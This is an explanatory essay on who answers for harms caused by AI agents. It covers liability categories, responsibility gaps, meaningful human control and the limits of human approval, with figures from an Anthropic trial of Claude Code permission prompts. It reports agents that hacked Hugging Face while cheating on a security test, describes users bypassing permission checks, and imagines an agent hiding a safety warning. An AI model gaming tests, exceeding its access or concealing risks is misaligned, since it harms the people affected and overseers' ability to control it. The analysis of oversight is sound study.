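Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, has proposed with Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain that the law should treat AI systems much as medieval English law treated dogs and wild animals. The owner of a dog can be liable when it bites someone, but a person bitten by a wolf has nobody to sue. Under their proposal, the law's treatment of a system would depend on how dangerous it is and how "domesticated" it is. Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026) explains the second factor as the system's relationship to a responsible party or how far people can control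 it. The two factors produce four categories, and Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes how the law would treat each one.

| Category | Danger | Domesticated? | Example | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pomeranian | Low | Yes | Air Canada's chatbot | The owner corrects mistakes and compensates victims |
| Pit bull | High | Yes | A system that helps to prioritise emergency patients | Closer regulation, with a liable owner |
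| Fox | Low | No | An open-source model that thousands of developers have copied and changed | Mostly tolerated, unless its creator was malicious or extremely careless |
| Wolf | High | No | An agent that empties people's cryptocurrency wallets and has no clear owner | Kept away from anything dangerous |

To tell these categories apart, Weinstock suggests digital "collars", standard data that identify an agent's owner and what the agent may do. A bank could block agents without one from its website. For agents that nobody can trace to a human, he suggests corporate-style liability and compensation from sources such as insurance pools or government funds. The pools could help victims, but corporate status would add little if an agent had neither assets nor officeholders, for the reasons Bryson and Rajagopalan give.

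The agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, are a good test of the scheme. In July 2026, according to Harvard Magazine, autonomous agents from OpenAI that were trying to cheat on a security test gained access to the internet and hacked into the platform, which surprised their creators. They were clearly dangerous, so they should be either pit bulls or wolves, but they fit both categories. They had an identifiable owner, OpenAI, as pit bulls do, but were outside its control during the attack, like wolves.

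The scheme gives two answers because "domesticated" can mean either owned or under control. A victim seeking compensation needs to know who owns the agent, while an engineer trying to prevent another attack needs to know whether anyone can stop it. A collar helps with the first problem but does little about the second, because an agent can break into a system without showing its collar. Regulators would do better to record ownership and control separately.

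They would also have to reassess the danger more often than with dogs. A dog's breed doesn't change, but an agent that only answers questions becomes much more dangerous when someone gives it access to a bank account. The category therefore has to depend on what a particular agent can access, so two agents running on the same model may belong in different categories.

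## Does anyone answer for a harm that no human chose or foresaw?

If an AI system can't take the blame for a harm it causes, people look for a human who can. They often find one, because somebody ignored a warning or skipped a check. Blame is harder to assign when everyone seems to have taken care. Philosophers disagree about whether these cases leave a responsibility gap. A hypothetical laboratory fire helps to compare their positions.

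A company laboratory uses an AI agent to look for a tougher coating. The agent chooses mixtures of three ingredients, and a robot makes and heats about 200 of them a day. The operator has approved a list of 40 ingredients, a maximum temperature and a maximum volume. She has checked all 780 pairs of ingredients for dangerous reactions, but not the 9,880 possible sets of three, most of which have no safety data. In the fifth week, the agent picks a mixture in which one ingredient triggers a violent reaction between the other two. The mixture catches fire as a technician opens the machine, and he burns his hands.

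| Party | What it controlled | What it could foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the agent | How the agent searches, and whether it looks for hazards before choosing a mixture | That some customers would let the agent handle flammable ingredients |
| Laboratory head | Whether to use the agent, and who may approach the machine while it runs | That the agent would try mixtures no chemist had tried |
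| Operator | The ingredients, the temperature and the volume | That a check of pairs might miss a reaction among three ingredients |
| Company | The money for training, safety reviews and fire protection | That a laboratory full of solvents may have a fire |

Although none of them chose this mixture or knew that it would ignite, they could all have known that a machine trying thousands of new mixtures might start a fire.

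### The argument for a gap

Matthias (2004) named the problem in *The responsibility gap*. He begins with the usual rule that the operator answers for the results if a machine works as its manual describes, and the manufacturer does if it doesn't. Someone who burns his house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the maker is responsible. The user has control because he knows what to expect, either from the manual or, in the case of candles, from common knowledge.

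Machines that learn don't fit this rule. Matthias imagines a robot dog that discovers it can save battery power by galloping, then runs into a small child. The manufacturer never programmed the gallop, and the parents never asked for it. His argument has five steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could choose freely between alternatives in the light of them.
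2. Some machines learn while they operate, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict or control everything they do.
3. When an action that they could not predict or control causes harm, neither of them is responsible for it.
4. People will not give up these machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.
5. There will therefore be more and more harms for which nobody is responsible, and society must either blame people unjustly or find another way of dealing with such harms.

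Matthias had in mind machines that keep changing their own rules, whereas the model behind a present-day agent may stay fixed while the agent works. This difference hardly matters in the case of the fire, because the agent based its choices on earlier results that nobody had seen when the operator approved its limits. She could not have predicted those choices whether or not the model stayed fixed.

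Matthias accepts that blameless accidents are not new. If an operator on Earth steers a rover into a hole on Mars during a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, nobody is responsible and society bears the loss. But he thinks errors have now become a normal part of how some machines work. A lift that learns by trial and error where to wait for passengers will sometimes wait on the wrong floor, and its manufacturer has to allow this so that the lift can improve.

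### Autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) reaches a stronger conclusion about war. In his example, an autonomous aircraft deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because guarding them as prisoners would take too many resources. It hasn't malfunctioned or mistaken them for someone else. A human pilot who did this would be charged with war crimes.

Sparrow doubts that anyone could justly face that charge. The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong people, and an autonomous system can by its nature make choices they did not predict. Sparrow compares blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the aircraft out. Sparrow thinks accepting such a risk is enough to make an officer responsible for artillery shells that land off target,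 but the more an aircraft chooses its own targets, the less the officer controls whom it kills. He also argues that nobody can punish the aircraft, because it can't suffer.

He then adds a moral premise that Matthias does not use, which is that a war is just only if someone can justly answer for the people killed in it. He reasons that fighting without such a person treats the enemy "like vermin", and concludes that armies should not use such weapons.

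Sparrow compares the weapons to child soldiers, who make their own decisions without fully understanding what they do. But this comparison also counts against his argument. If a commander sent children into battle and they shot civilians, many people would blame him for the shootings, even though he did not choose the victims. He sent out armed fighters knowing he could not control them, which makes his guilt worse. An officer who launches an aircraft that might bomb prisoners seems in much the same position.

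Sparrow's premise about war is also hard to apply to the laboratory. The technician deserves an explanation and probably compensation, but it doesn't follow that the company acts wrongly by running a laboratory where accidents can happen that are nobody's fault. Sparrow allows for accidents in war and objects only to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible.

### What exactly is missing?

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021) that the debate has often focused on one part of a larger problem. They distinguish four gaps, all of which could appear in the laboratory.

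| Gap | What is missing | How it could appear in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame for the harm | Everyone involved has a good excuse |
| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their actions to one another | The operator cannot tell the technician why the agent picked that mixture |
| Public accountability | Public bodies' ability to explain their decisions to citizens | A safety inspectorate had approved the laboratory with software whose supplier won't reveal how it works |
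| Active responsibility | People who recognise their duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | The developer leaves chemical safety to its customers, who assume that the developer has dealt with it |

Matthias and Sparrow mainly discuss culpability. The gap in active responsibility, by contrast, exists before anything goes wrong, so people can close it in time. In the laboratory, a written agreement about who checks mixtures of three ingredients might have prevented the fire.

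In *Responsibility Gaps*, a survey of the debate, Da Silva (2024) warns against treating the four gaps as one problem, because a remedy for one may not fix another. If the agent had kept a perfect record of its reasoning, the operator could have explained its choice to the technician, but the technician would still have had no one to blame.

In 2016 the philosopher John Danaher described a "retribution gap", which arises when people want to see someone punished for a harm but nobody is a fitting target. He worries that people may then look for a scapegoat, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci share this worry. In the laboratory the scapegoat would probably be the operator, because her name is on the approval. But wanting to punish somebody doesn't show that anybody deserves it. Da Silva points out that a person who loses their home in a storm may also want to hold someone responsible, although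 everyone in the debate agrees that this would be unreasonable.

### Carelessness or accident?

Königs calls responsibility gaps a "philosophical mirage". As Da Silva summarises his view, AI systems do not cause harm independently of the people who build and use them, and the harms result from those people's recklessness or malice. Königs therefore disputes step 2 of Matthias's argument, that learning machines escape human control. In the laboratory, an investigator would soon ask why the operator checked only pairs of ingredients when the agent was mixing three, and why a technician could open the machine while it was running.

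Many real investigations would probably end this way, but the argument depends on finding somebody who was careless. Suppose the laboratory had first tested a tiny amount of every mixture behind a screen, and this one had passed. Suppose the machine also locked its door during each reaction, and the mixture ignited an hour after the reaction seemed to have finished. It would then be hard to call anybody reckless, and anyone who denies the gap would need a different argument.

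In 2016, Simpson and Müller rejected the dilemma in step 5, with an argument that Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss. Simpson and Müller accept that nobody is to blame for some accidents with AI, but deny that this is a moral problem. Bridges sometimes collapse even though engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept this. They argue that society must reduce the total risk from a technology and keep the risk to each person low. If developers make failures as rare as technology allows, nobody needs to be to blame for the accidents that remain.

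Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled the hardest question, which is what counts as reasonable care with AI. They also don't want engineers to decide it alone. Courts in medical negligence cases have moved away from relying entirely on doctors' opinions, partly because these can reflect the profession's interests instead of the public's.

Himmelreich proposed a test in 2019 that helps to separate responsibility gaps from ordinary accidents. According to Da Silva, it has three conditions: something with only a minimal capacity to act, such as a machine, performed the action; nobody is responsible for it; and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

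If a chemist had picked the mixture after taking every reasonable precaution, people would call the fire an accident. Having software make the choice doesn't turn that accident into a responsibility gap. But suppose the agent had found an old report of a similar mixture catching fire and had gone ahead without telling anyone. A chemist who did that would be to blame, so this version of the fire could be a gap. Even then, the developer could have made the agent report such warnings, and may have been careless not to.

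Tigard objects to Matthias's move from blame to responsibility in general. Even if nobody meets the conditions for blame in step 1, people can still give reasons for what they did, and Tigard thinks this can close some apparent gaps. The laboratory head could explain to the technician why she used the agent and what precautions she took. This may be most of what he wants, but Da Silva notes that an explanation isn't enough if he wants redress.

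These replies rest on different ideas of responsibility, so people who agree on all the facts of the fire could still disagree about whether it leaves a responsibility gap. Oimann and Tollon (2025), in *Responsibility gaps and technology*, conclude that the problem lies in how people think about responsibility, not in any advanced technology.

### Many hands

Writers on government worried about the problem of many hands long before learning machines were common. The problem is that when many people contribute to an outcome, it may be difficult even in principle to say who is responsible for it. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that the AI responsibility gap reduces either to this problem or to the question of whether a group can be responsible as a group.

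The fire fits this description well, because the developer, the laboratory head, the operator and the company each contributed a little to it. But a hobbyist who built the agent and the robot himself, and worked alone, would have no colleagues to share the blame with, and he could not have predicted the mixture either. The reduction may still work if he built the agent on a model that many other people had trained. Otherwise, unpredictability seems to be a separate problem from the number of people involved.

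Responsibility can also become unclear in a small group with no AI involved. Da Silva describes a voting puzzle that a safety committee could easily run into. Suppose its three members can approve the laboratory's plans only if the ingredients, the temperature limit and the fire protection are all adequate. Each member finds a different item inadequate, so when they vote on the items separately, each passes two to one. The committee then approves plans that every member considers unsafe. Each member can truthfully say that she voted against something essential, though any of them could have asked for a final vote on the plans as a whole.

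In 1996, Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing. One is the problem of many hands, and the other three could also appear after the fire. The developer could call the agent's choice the kind of bug that all software has. The operator could blame the computer. The developer could also keep ownership of the agent while using licence terms to refuse liability for any damage.

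These three are excuses, and they don't show that nobody was in control. The one about bugs resembles Matthias's argument that errors are inevitable in machines that learn by trial and error, whereas Nissenbaum regarded the belief that bugs are inevitable as an obstacle to accountability. Both could be right, because a developer may be unable to prevent every error and still be able to choose where the errors happen, for example by letting the agent learn with harmless ingredients first.

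### Too much responsibility

Kiener argues in *AI and Responsibility* that harms caused by AI leave too many people responsible. He means that they are answerable, so they must explain and justify their conduct to those they have harmed. In his account, a person is answerable for a harm if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that type of harm, even if she did nothing wrong.

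Kiener's main example, borrowed from the philosopher Bernard Williams, is a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. Most people would find the driver callous if he called it bad luck and said it had nothing to do with him. The driver owes the parents an account of what happened, an acknowledgement of his part and an assurance that he took care. Kiener explains this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. A parent who fails to take her children to the beach, even for a good reason, still has a reason to do the next best thing, such as taking them the next day. The driver had a duty to prevent accidents, and answering to the parents is part of the next best thing.

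Kiener applies the same reasoning to a crash that involves two blameless people. Carol writes software that makes a car speed up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan fits tyres that save fuel but grip poorly in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres alone would have caused the crash. Kiener holds that Carol and Dan are each answerable for the whole crash, because one person's responsibility doesn't shrink when someone else is also responsible.

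By this standard, the developer, the laboratory head, the operator and whoever decided how much to spend on fire protection must all answer to the technician. If the technician made the fire worse by opening the door, and he too had a duty to guard against fires, he is also answerable. This only means that the others may ask him what he did and why.

Kiener therefore rejects step 1 of Matthias's argument as applied to answerability, which doesn't depend on foresight or full control. Matthias also includes being able to explain one's intentions and beliefs in what responsibility means, so the two are at least partly discussing the same thing. But Matthias was mainly worried that people would be blamed unjustly, and Kiener's account doesn't make blameless people blameworthy. Kiener reserves blame for cases in which an inquiry finds fault, and challenges anyone who still sees a gap to explain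 why more blame is needed.

Kiener argues that with so many people answerable, nobody can question them all, and that picking out a few would be arbitrary and unjust. But he allows that those who bear more responsibility may have a stronger duty to answer, and that it may be appropriate to approach them first. As a partial solution, then, the technician could begin with the laboratory head, who decided to use the agent and set the rules for working near it.

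### Taking responsibility without fault

Another solution is for someone to volunteer to take responsibility. Kiener's earlier paper, *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?*, examines whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI by saying so. In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for whatever autonomous devices do.

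The head of the laboratory could sign a statement before the agent starts work, promising to answer for anything it does within the approved limits. After the fire, the technician would know whom to ask. The head would have to explain what happened, see that he was compensated and change the procedure, and he would not have to prove that she was at fault.

Critics object that saying "I am responsible" can't make someone responsible if she wasn't already. Kiener now replies that the head was already answerable, along with many others. By making the statement, she gives people permission to direct their questions to her, so it is no longer unfair to single her out.

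Such a promise has less effect on blame. Signing doesn't make the head careless if she took every reasonable precaution, and if she didn't, she was to blame before she signed. Da Silva reports that the philosopher David Enoch, who also defends the idea of taking responsibility, thinks a person can't choose to accept blame. So a volunteer can provide answers and compensation even though nobody deserves blame for the fire.

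A promise to answer for the result also does little good if the wrong person makes it. A junior operator who signs under pressure has neither the authority to stop the project nor the money to compensate anyone, and her signature makes her a convenient scapegoat. Even when the right person signs, others may become less careful because someone else has accepted responsibility, so the laboratory head would do well to keep asking the developer about its safety checks.

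### When a gap might be welcome

Danaher later argued that responsibility gaps are sometimes desirable in tragic choices, where even the right decision does serious harm. Da Silva describes three ways of dealing with such choices. People can deny that the choice is tragic, make it themselves and bear the consequences, or delegate it. Danaher thinks delegating to machines is sometimes best, even if nobody is then responsible for the harm, because a machine doesn't suffer anguish over what it has done.

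If the fire spreads, a control system might have to act within seconds. It could flood the room with a gas that would put out the fire before it reached a crowded office, but that might kill the trapped technician. A person who pressed the button might never get over it, even if everyone agreed that she had done the right thing, and leaving the decision to a machine could spare her this.

The argument is humane, but it covers fewer cases than it may seem to, and Danaher himself does not think every gap is welcome. Somebody still has to decide beforehand what the system should do in such a fire, though that choice is probably easier to make at a desk than during an emergency. The agent's original choice of mixture was not a tragic choice, because a slower search or better shielding would have made the fire less likely or less harmful for a modest amount of time or money.

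A year earlier, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci had warned that the more easily people can avoid blame, the less incentive they have to prevent harm. The company might spend less on fire protection if it knew that nobody would have to answer for the agent's mistakes. This is a strong objection to excusing people who could have made the laboratory safer, but a weaker one to excusing the person at the button, because fear of blame would not have given her a better option.

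### The kind of harm or the particular event

Much of the disagreement depends on what people must be able to foresee. Suppose each mixture independently has a 1 in 5,000 chance of catching fire. The operator can be 99.98% confident that any given mixture won't catch fire, but if the laboratory tries all 9,880, the chance of at least one fire is about 86% (1 − 0.9998⁹⁸⁸⁰). She should therefore expect a fire, even though she can't predict which mixture will cause it.

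Matthias considers only the particular event. He grants that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling a risky lift without a proper warning, but treats this as separate from responsibility for what the lift does on a given day. He also dismisses statistics on lift performance as "not a useful answer to the responsibility question". Kiener, by contrast, ties people's duties to types of harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci likewise think that a commander with enough knowledge and training can be culpable for civilian deaths if he knowingly deployed an unpredictable system.

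Everyday judgements support the broader view. A driver who throws lit cigarettes out of his window all summer doesn't know which one will start a fire, but he is to blame when one does. People aren't always to blame, however, for a kind of harm they foresaw. A surgeon knows that a few of her next thousand patients will develop infections no matter how carefully she works. She isn't to blame for them, because the risk is worth taking and she has done what she reasonably can to reduce it. A laboratory that let people open an unshielded machine when the chance of a fire was 86% would be more like the driver.

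That leaves harms of a kind that nobody could have foreseen, which depends on how specifically the kind is described. Almost anyone can foresee that an AI agent might do some harm, but that is too vague to suggest a precaution, and a fire from three particular ingredients on a particular afternoon is so specific that hardly anyone could foresee it. A useful description is between the two, and just specific enough to act on. For example, a laboratory that foresees "a fire in a machine that mixes untested solvents" can fit a shield.

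What people can foresee changes with experience. Before July 2026, a developer might have claimed that nobody could expect agents to break into another company's platform to cheat on a test. Since the attack on Hugging Face, anyone who gives similar agents a similar task can no longer claim that.

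## Does human approval keep a human in control?

A common way to prevent foreseeable harm is to have a person approve what an AI system does, but that person can approve an action without understanding it or having any real chance to stop it. Many policies on government algorithms require human approval, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Approval also seems to settle who answers for a decision, because a named person approved it.

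Suppose a wholesaler uses an AI agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads emailed invoices, matches them to orders and sends the money. A fraudster sends an invoice that looks like a regular supplier's, with a genuine order number but a different bank account. To stop the payment, someone would need to see enough to suspect fraud before the agent sends the money.

### Four forms of oversight

| Form of oversight | What the person knows when deciding | What can happen to the false invoice |
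|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | The details of this payment, as far as the screen shows them | The clerk can refuse it if she notices the new account |
| Approving limits in advance | The rules and the agent's past record, but none of the invoices to come | A rule against unconfirmed accounts stops it, but a cap on the amount may not |
| Monitoring with the power to stop | What the agent is doing now, if the display keeps up | The clerk has to notice it before the money leaves |
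| Reviewing afterwards | What the agent did and some of the consequences, such as a supplier's complaint | The money may be gone, but the company can prevent the next fraud |

The person who reviews a payment after it is made usually knows the most about it but has the least power to change the outcome. Reviewing afterwards may be good enough if the company can easily reverse its mistakes. People who monitor payments need time to react, which a company can give them by holding every payment to a new account for a day.

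Someone who sets limits in advance knows nothing about the particular invoice, but can spend a week on the rules instead of seconds on each payment. The Toronto chemists set such limits for their agent. Limits work well for dangers that people can describe beforehand.

Approving each action gives the clerk the most direct power over it, but what she knows about the action may come from the agent. If the agent labels the false invoice "routine payment to a regular supplier", she sees its mistake presented as a fact. She needs information from another source, such as the account number the supplier gave when it first signed up.

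### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on autonomous weapons. Many governments agreed that humans should keep control over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what this required. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tried to provide one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), which argues that being "in the loop" is not enough. Someone who presses a button whenever a light comes on is in the loop, but may have too little information or too few options to control the result.

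Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven base their theory of meaningful human control on an account of moral responsibility by the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, in which people are responsible for an action if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. A severe phobia can stop someone from acting on a reason he recognises, and a brainwashed person acts on reasons that somebody else put there. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an autonomous system as part of the process through which people act, and then derive two conditions that the system must meet to be under meaningful human control.

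*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend, and that it still responds correctly if those facts change. A system can give good results without tracking. For example, an image classifier seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was really detecting snow, which was in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

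*Tracing* requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. Suppose programmers know a weapon's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody then meets both requirements, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say this leaves a responsibility gap.

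The wholesaler wants to pay the people it owes and nobody else. If its agent pays any invoice with a valid order number, it will work until somebody puts a valid number on a false invoice, just as the classifier worked until it was shown a husky in the snow. The company can test tracking by sending the agent altered invoices, duplicates and bills for goods that never arrived, and checking whether it withholds payment.

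The company could let the agent pay only accounts that an employee has confirmed by telephone, so that the agent doesn't have to recognise every fraud itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this kind of solution. They suggest that separate lanes could keep an automated car under meaningful control even if it can't deal safely with cyclists.

Tracing fails if the clerk knows she will have to answer for bad payments but not that the agent ignores changes of account, while the developer knows about this flaw but assumes that customers check. Giving the clerk an "approve" button doesn't solve this, but teaching her what the agent misses would help, as would having a finance director who knows its weaknesses and accepts responsibility for using it.

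The agent could therefore meet both conditions for meaningful human control without anyone reviewing individual payments, and it could fail both even if a clerk approved every one.

The theory leaves a lot open, including whose reasons are relevant and how reliably the system must respond to them. A finance director might tell the agent to pay small suppliers late because they can't risk complaining. If the agent obeys, it tracks her reasons but not the suppliers'. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under meaningful human control and still pursue bad goals. In this case, human control means someone can be blamed for the late payments, but it doesn't prevent them.

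### The arithmetic of approval

Some invented figures illustrate how much work it takes to approve everything. Suppose the agent makes 400 requests a day and the clerk spends 30 seconds on each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. Over 250 working days she sees 100,000 requests. If 1 in 1,000 is harmful and she catches 70% of those, 30 of the year's 100 harmful requests go through.

At this rate she gets a harmful request about once every two and a half days, after approving roughly a thousand harmless ones. Anyone would find it hard to stay alert under these conditions. Spending a full minute on each request would take 6 hours and 40 minutes a day, and still wouldn't help if the screen didn't show that the account had changed.

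She could instead use the same 3 hours and 20 minutes to examine 20 requests a day for ten minutes each, which is long enough to call a supplier. An automatic check would have to select the 20. If it selects 90 of the year's 100 harmful requests and she catches 90% of those, she stops 81 and the other 19 go through.

This is an improvement, but 10 of those 19 never reach her. The company would learn more by sending false invoices of its own, and counting how many the check and the clerk each catch, than by looking at a random sample of the requests that the check lets through. Only 10 in 95,000 of those requests are harmful, so a sample of 1,000 would include one only about a tenth of the time.

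### How much do reviewers catch?

Anthropic commissioned a test of this kind for Claude Code, an AI agent that writes software and runs commands on a user's computer. In its usual form, the agent asks for permission before running many of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a trial in which 1,053 paid professional testers did coding work in an environment set up for the study. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command.

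Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Auto mode, an automatic check that Anthropic was about to make the default for many users, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. If the wholesaler's clerk refused harmful requests at the same rate as the testers, about 86 of the year's 100 would go through instead of 30.

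Human approval of this kind added almost nothing to auto mode's automatic check. The testers refused only six commands that auto mode allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937.

The results fit automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The drop over a session suggests that repetition makes people less careful, but it can't be the whole explanation, since most testers also approved the dangerous command early on. They may have cared less because the code wasn't theirs, in which case ordinary users would be more careful than the trial suggests. But knowing that someone was evaluating them could have made the testers more careful than usual.

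Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it was announcing that most users would no longer see these requests by default. Anthropic does not report how often auto mode would have blocked harmless commands in the trial, and a check that blocked every command would have scored 100%. An independent trial that measured both kinds of mistake would be more convincing.

In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests. This alone doesn't show that they are careless, since most commands are probably safe. But they reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they don't agree to everything. Plans give them an aim to assess and come up less often than requests to run a command. This is a good reason to ask people a few substantial questions instead of many small ones, although the agent may not follow a plan they approve.

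Many users also avoid the approval requests. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. A company may therefore require a human to approve every action without knowing that its staff have switched the approvals off.

Experienced users seem to move from approving actions to monitoring them. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports on an earlier Anthropic study of how people use agents. New users let Claude Code run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. The share of work steps that users interrupt also rises with experience, from about 5% to 9%. Anthropic thinks experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

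That is plausible, but the figures don't show that people step in at the right moments. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic also found some form of human oversight for 87% of agents' actions on simple tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to notice.

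Governments often rely on human oversight to make an algorithm acceptable. Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that legislators have not properly examined whether this oversight works. He warns that if people can't oversee algorithms as intended, oversight policies will reduce scrutiny of the algorithms without fixing their flaws. For example, an agency could answer critics of an unfair benefits system by pointing to the official who signs each decision.

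Benefits officials might not do as badly as the coding testers in the trial, since they may have more time and know their cases better. A government could test this by planting wrong recommendations among the real ones and publishing the share that officials catch. Without that figure, the public has little reason to be reassured by an official's signature.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. This advice is consistent with its findings if such reviews are rare and the reviewer knows the system well.

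### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

An attentive overseer also needs the skill to recognise a problem and deal with it. Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can undermine this skill. *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight* (da Silva, Du and Eyal, 2026) summarises her argument that automating routine work makes the remaining human work more important. People have to watch for rare, serious failures, but they lose the skills to intervene because they no longer do the work themselves.

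A clerk who has paid invoices by hand for years may know that a certain supplier never changes its bank, or always writes the date the same way. Her successor, who has only approved the agent's requests, has had less chance to learn this. If the agent handles the easy invoices and refers the rest to her, she also has to start with the hardest cases.

Da Silva and colleagues apply the argument to self-driving laboratories. They worry that young scientists will never learn how a pipette feels when something is wrong, or when to distrust an automated result, and that experienced scientists will forget. They also cite Endsley (2023), who argues that as AI becomes more capable and adaptive, its limits become harder for people to understand, even though people still have to step in when it fails.

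This opinion article in the journal *Digital Discovery* doesn't measure whether scientists in automated laboratories are losing skills. It also uses its examples inconsistently, presenting the A-Lab as a warning and then praising a 2023 project by Szymanski and colleagues that appears to be the A-Lab.

The A-Lab dispute supports part of the argument, because the critics needed expert knowledge of disordered crystals to find the errors. But that knowledge was about interpreting X-ray patterns, not mixing powders by hand. A laboratory can do without some manual skills if it has another way to find the faults they used to reveal, as when the Toronto agent detected its two failed wells.

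Where the skill does matter, people have to keep practising it. The wholesaler could have its clerk pay invoices without the agent one day a month, and show her past frauds mixed in with genuine invoices. This would take up some of the time that automation was supposed to save, so managers will be tempted to drop it after a few years without incident.

### The moral crumple zone

When oversight fails, the person who gave the approval is the easiest to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can be blamed for an automated system they had little control over. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and protects the technology's reputation.

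One of her cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Two workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically and backup pumps started. But a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water drain away, and other valves that workers had left closed after a test two days earlier kept the backup water out.

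Nothing in the control room showed that those valves were closed, and no instrument directly showed the level of cooling water in the steam generator tank. The operators had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. They wrongly concluded that there was too much water and shut off the remaining backup pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Newspapers mainly blamed human error. The presidential commission that investigated the accident described problems throughout the system, but it also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been only a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators' actions made the accident worse. She objects that blaming them leaves out the designers of the control room, the regulators who neglected valve maintenance, and the managers who had kept the reactor running despite weeks of trouble with the clogged pipe.

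The wholesaler's clerk could be in a similar position. A log would prove that she had approved the fraudulent payment, but it might not record that she had 30 seconds to decide and that her screen didn't show the supplier's old account number. Investigators should therefore find out how other competent people perform in the same job. In Anthropic's trial, more than 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command, so it would make little sense to single out one of them as unusually careless.

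The public may also judge the human more harshly than the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked people to judge stories in which a car kills a pedestrian. In the main stories, either a human or a machine drove, and the other was supposed to step in if the driver made a mistake.

In some stories the car was on a safe course until the second driver swerved into the pedestrian. Participants mostly blamed the driver who swerved, and it made little difference whether that driver was a human or a machine. In other stories the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to step in. Both drivers had made a mistake, but participants blamed the machine less than the human.

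The first two studies measured this effect with 786 and 382 participants. In the second, the machine's average rating for blame and causal responsibility combined was 75.6 when it was driving alone, 59.5 when a human was supposed to supervise it, and 48.5 when it was supposed to supervise a human. These ratings cover both the car and the company that made it.

Awad and colleagues included a car with two machine drivers to test whether the machine got less blame simply because somebody else was also at fault. The main machine driver's rating was 68.0 when its backup was another machine but 57.2 when its backup was a human. Participants may have regarded the two machines as one company's product, which had failed twice. But this doesn't explain why they blamed the human more than the machine for the same mistake. Low expectations of machines don't explain it either, because participants rated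 the human and the machine as equally competent.

The effect didn't appear in a third study, in which the drivers had to choose between hitting one pedestrian and hitting five. People's reactions to short stories are also a limited guide to what jurors would decide after hearing evidence for days. Still, the results suggest a company could attract less blame by adding a human supervisor who rarely prevents an accident. Awad and colleagues fear that juries would react too weakly to faulty machines, and suggest national safety rules may work better than lawsuits.

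### When the person in charge wants the harm

Approval protects other people only if the person giving it wants to protect them. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) examines what people ask machines to do when cheating pays. Participants saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported.

In the first study, researchers randomly assigned 597 people to one of four conditions, in which they either reported the numbers themselves or had a machine do it.

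| How participants reported the rolls | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the numbers themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine which number to report for each roll | About 75% |
| Chose an honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest set of examples to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

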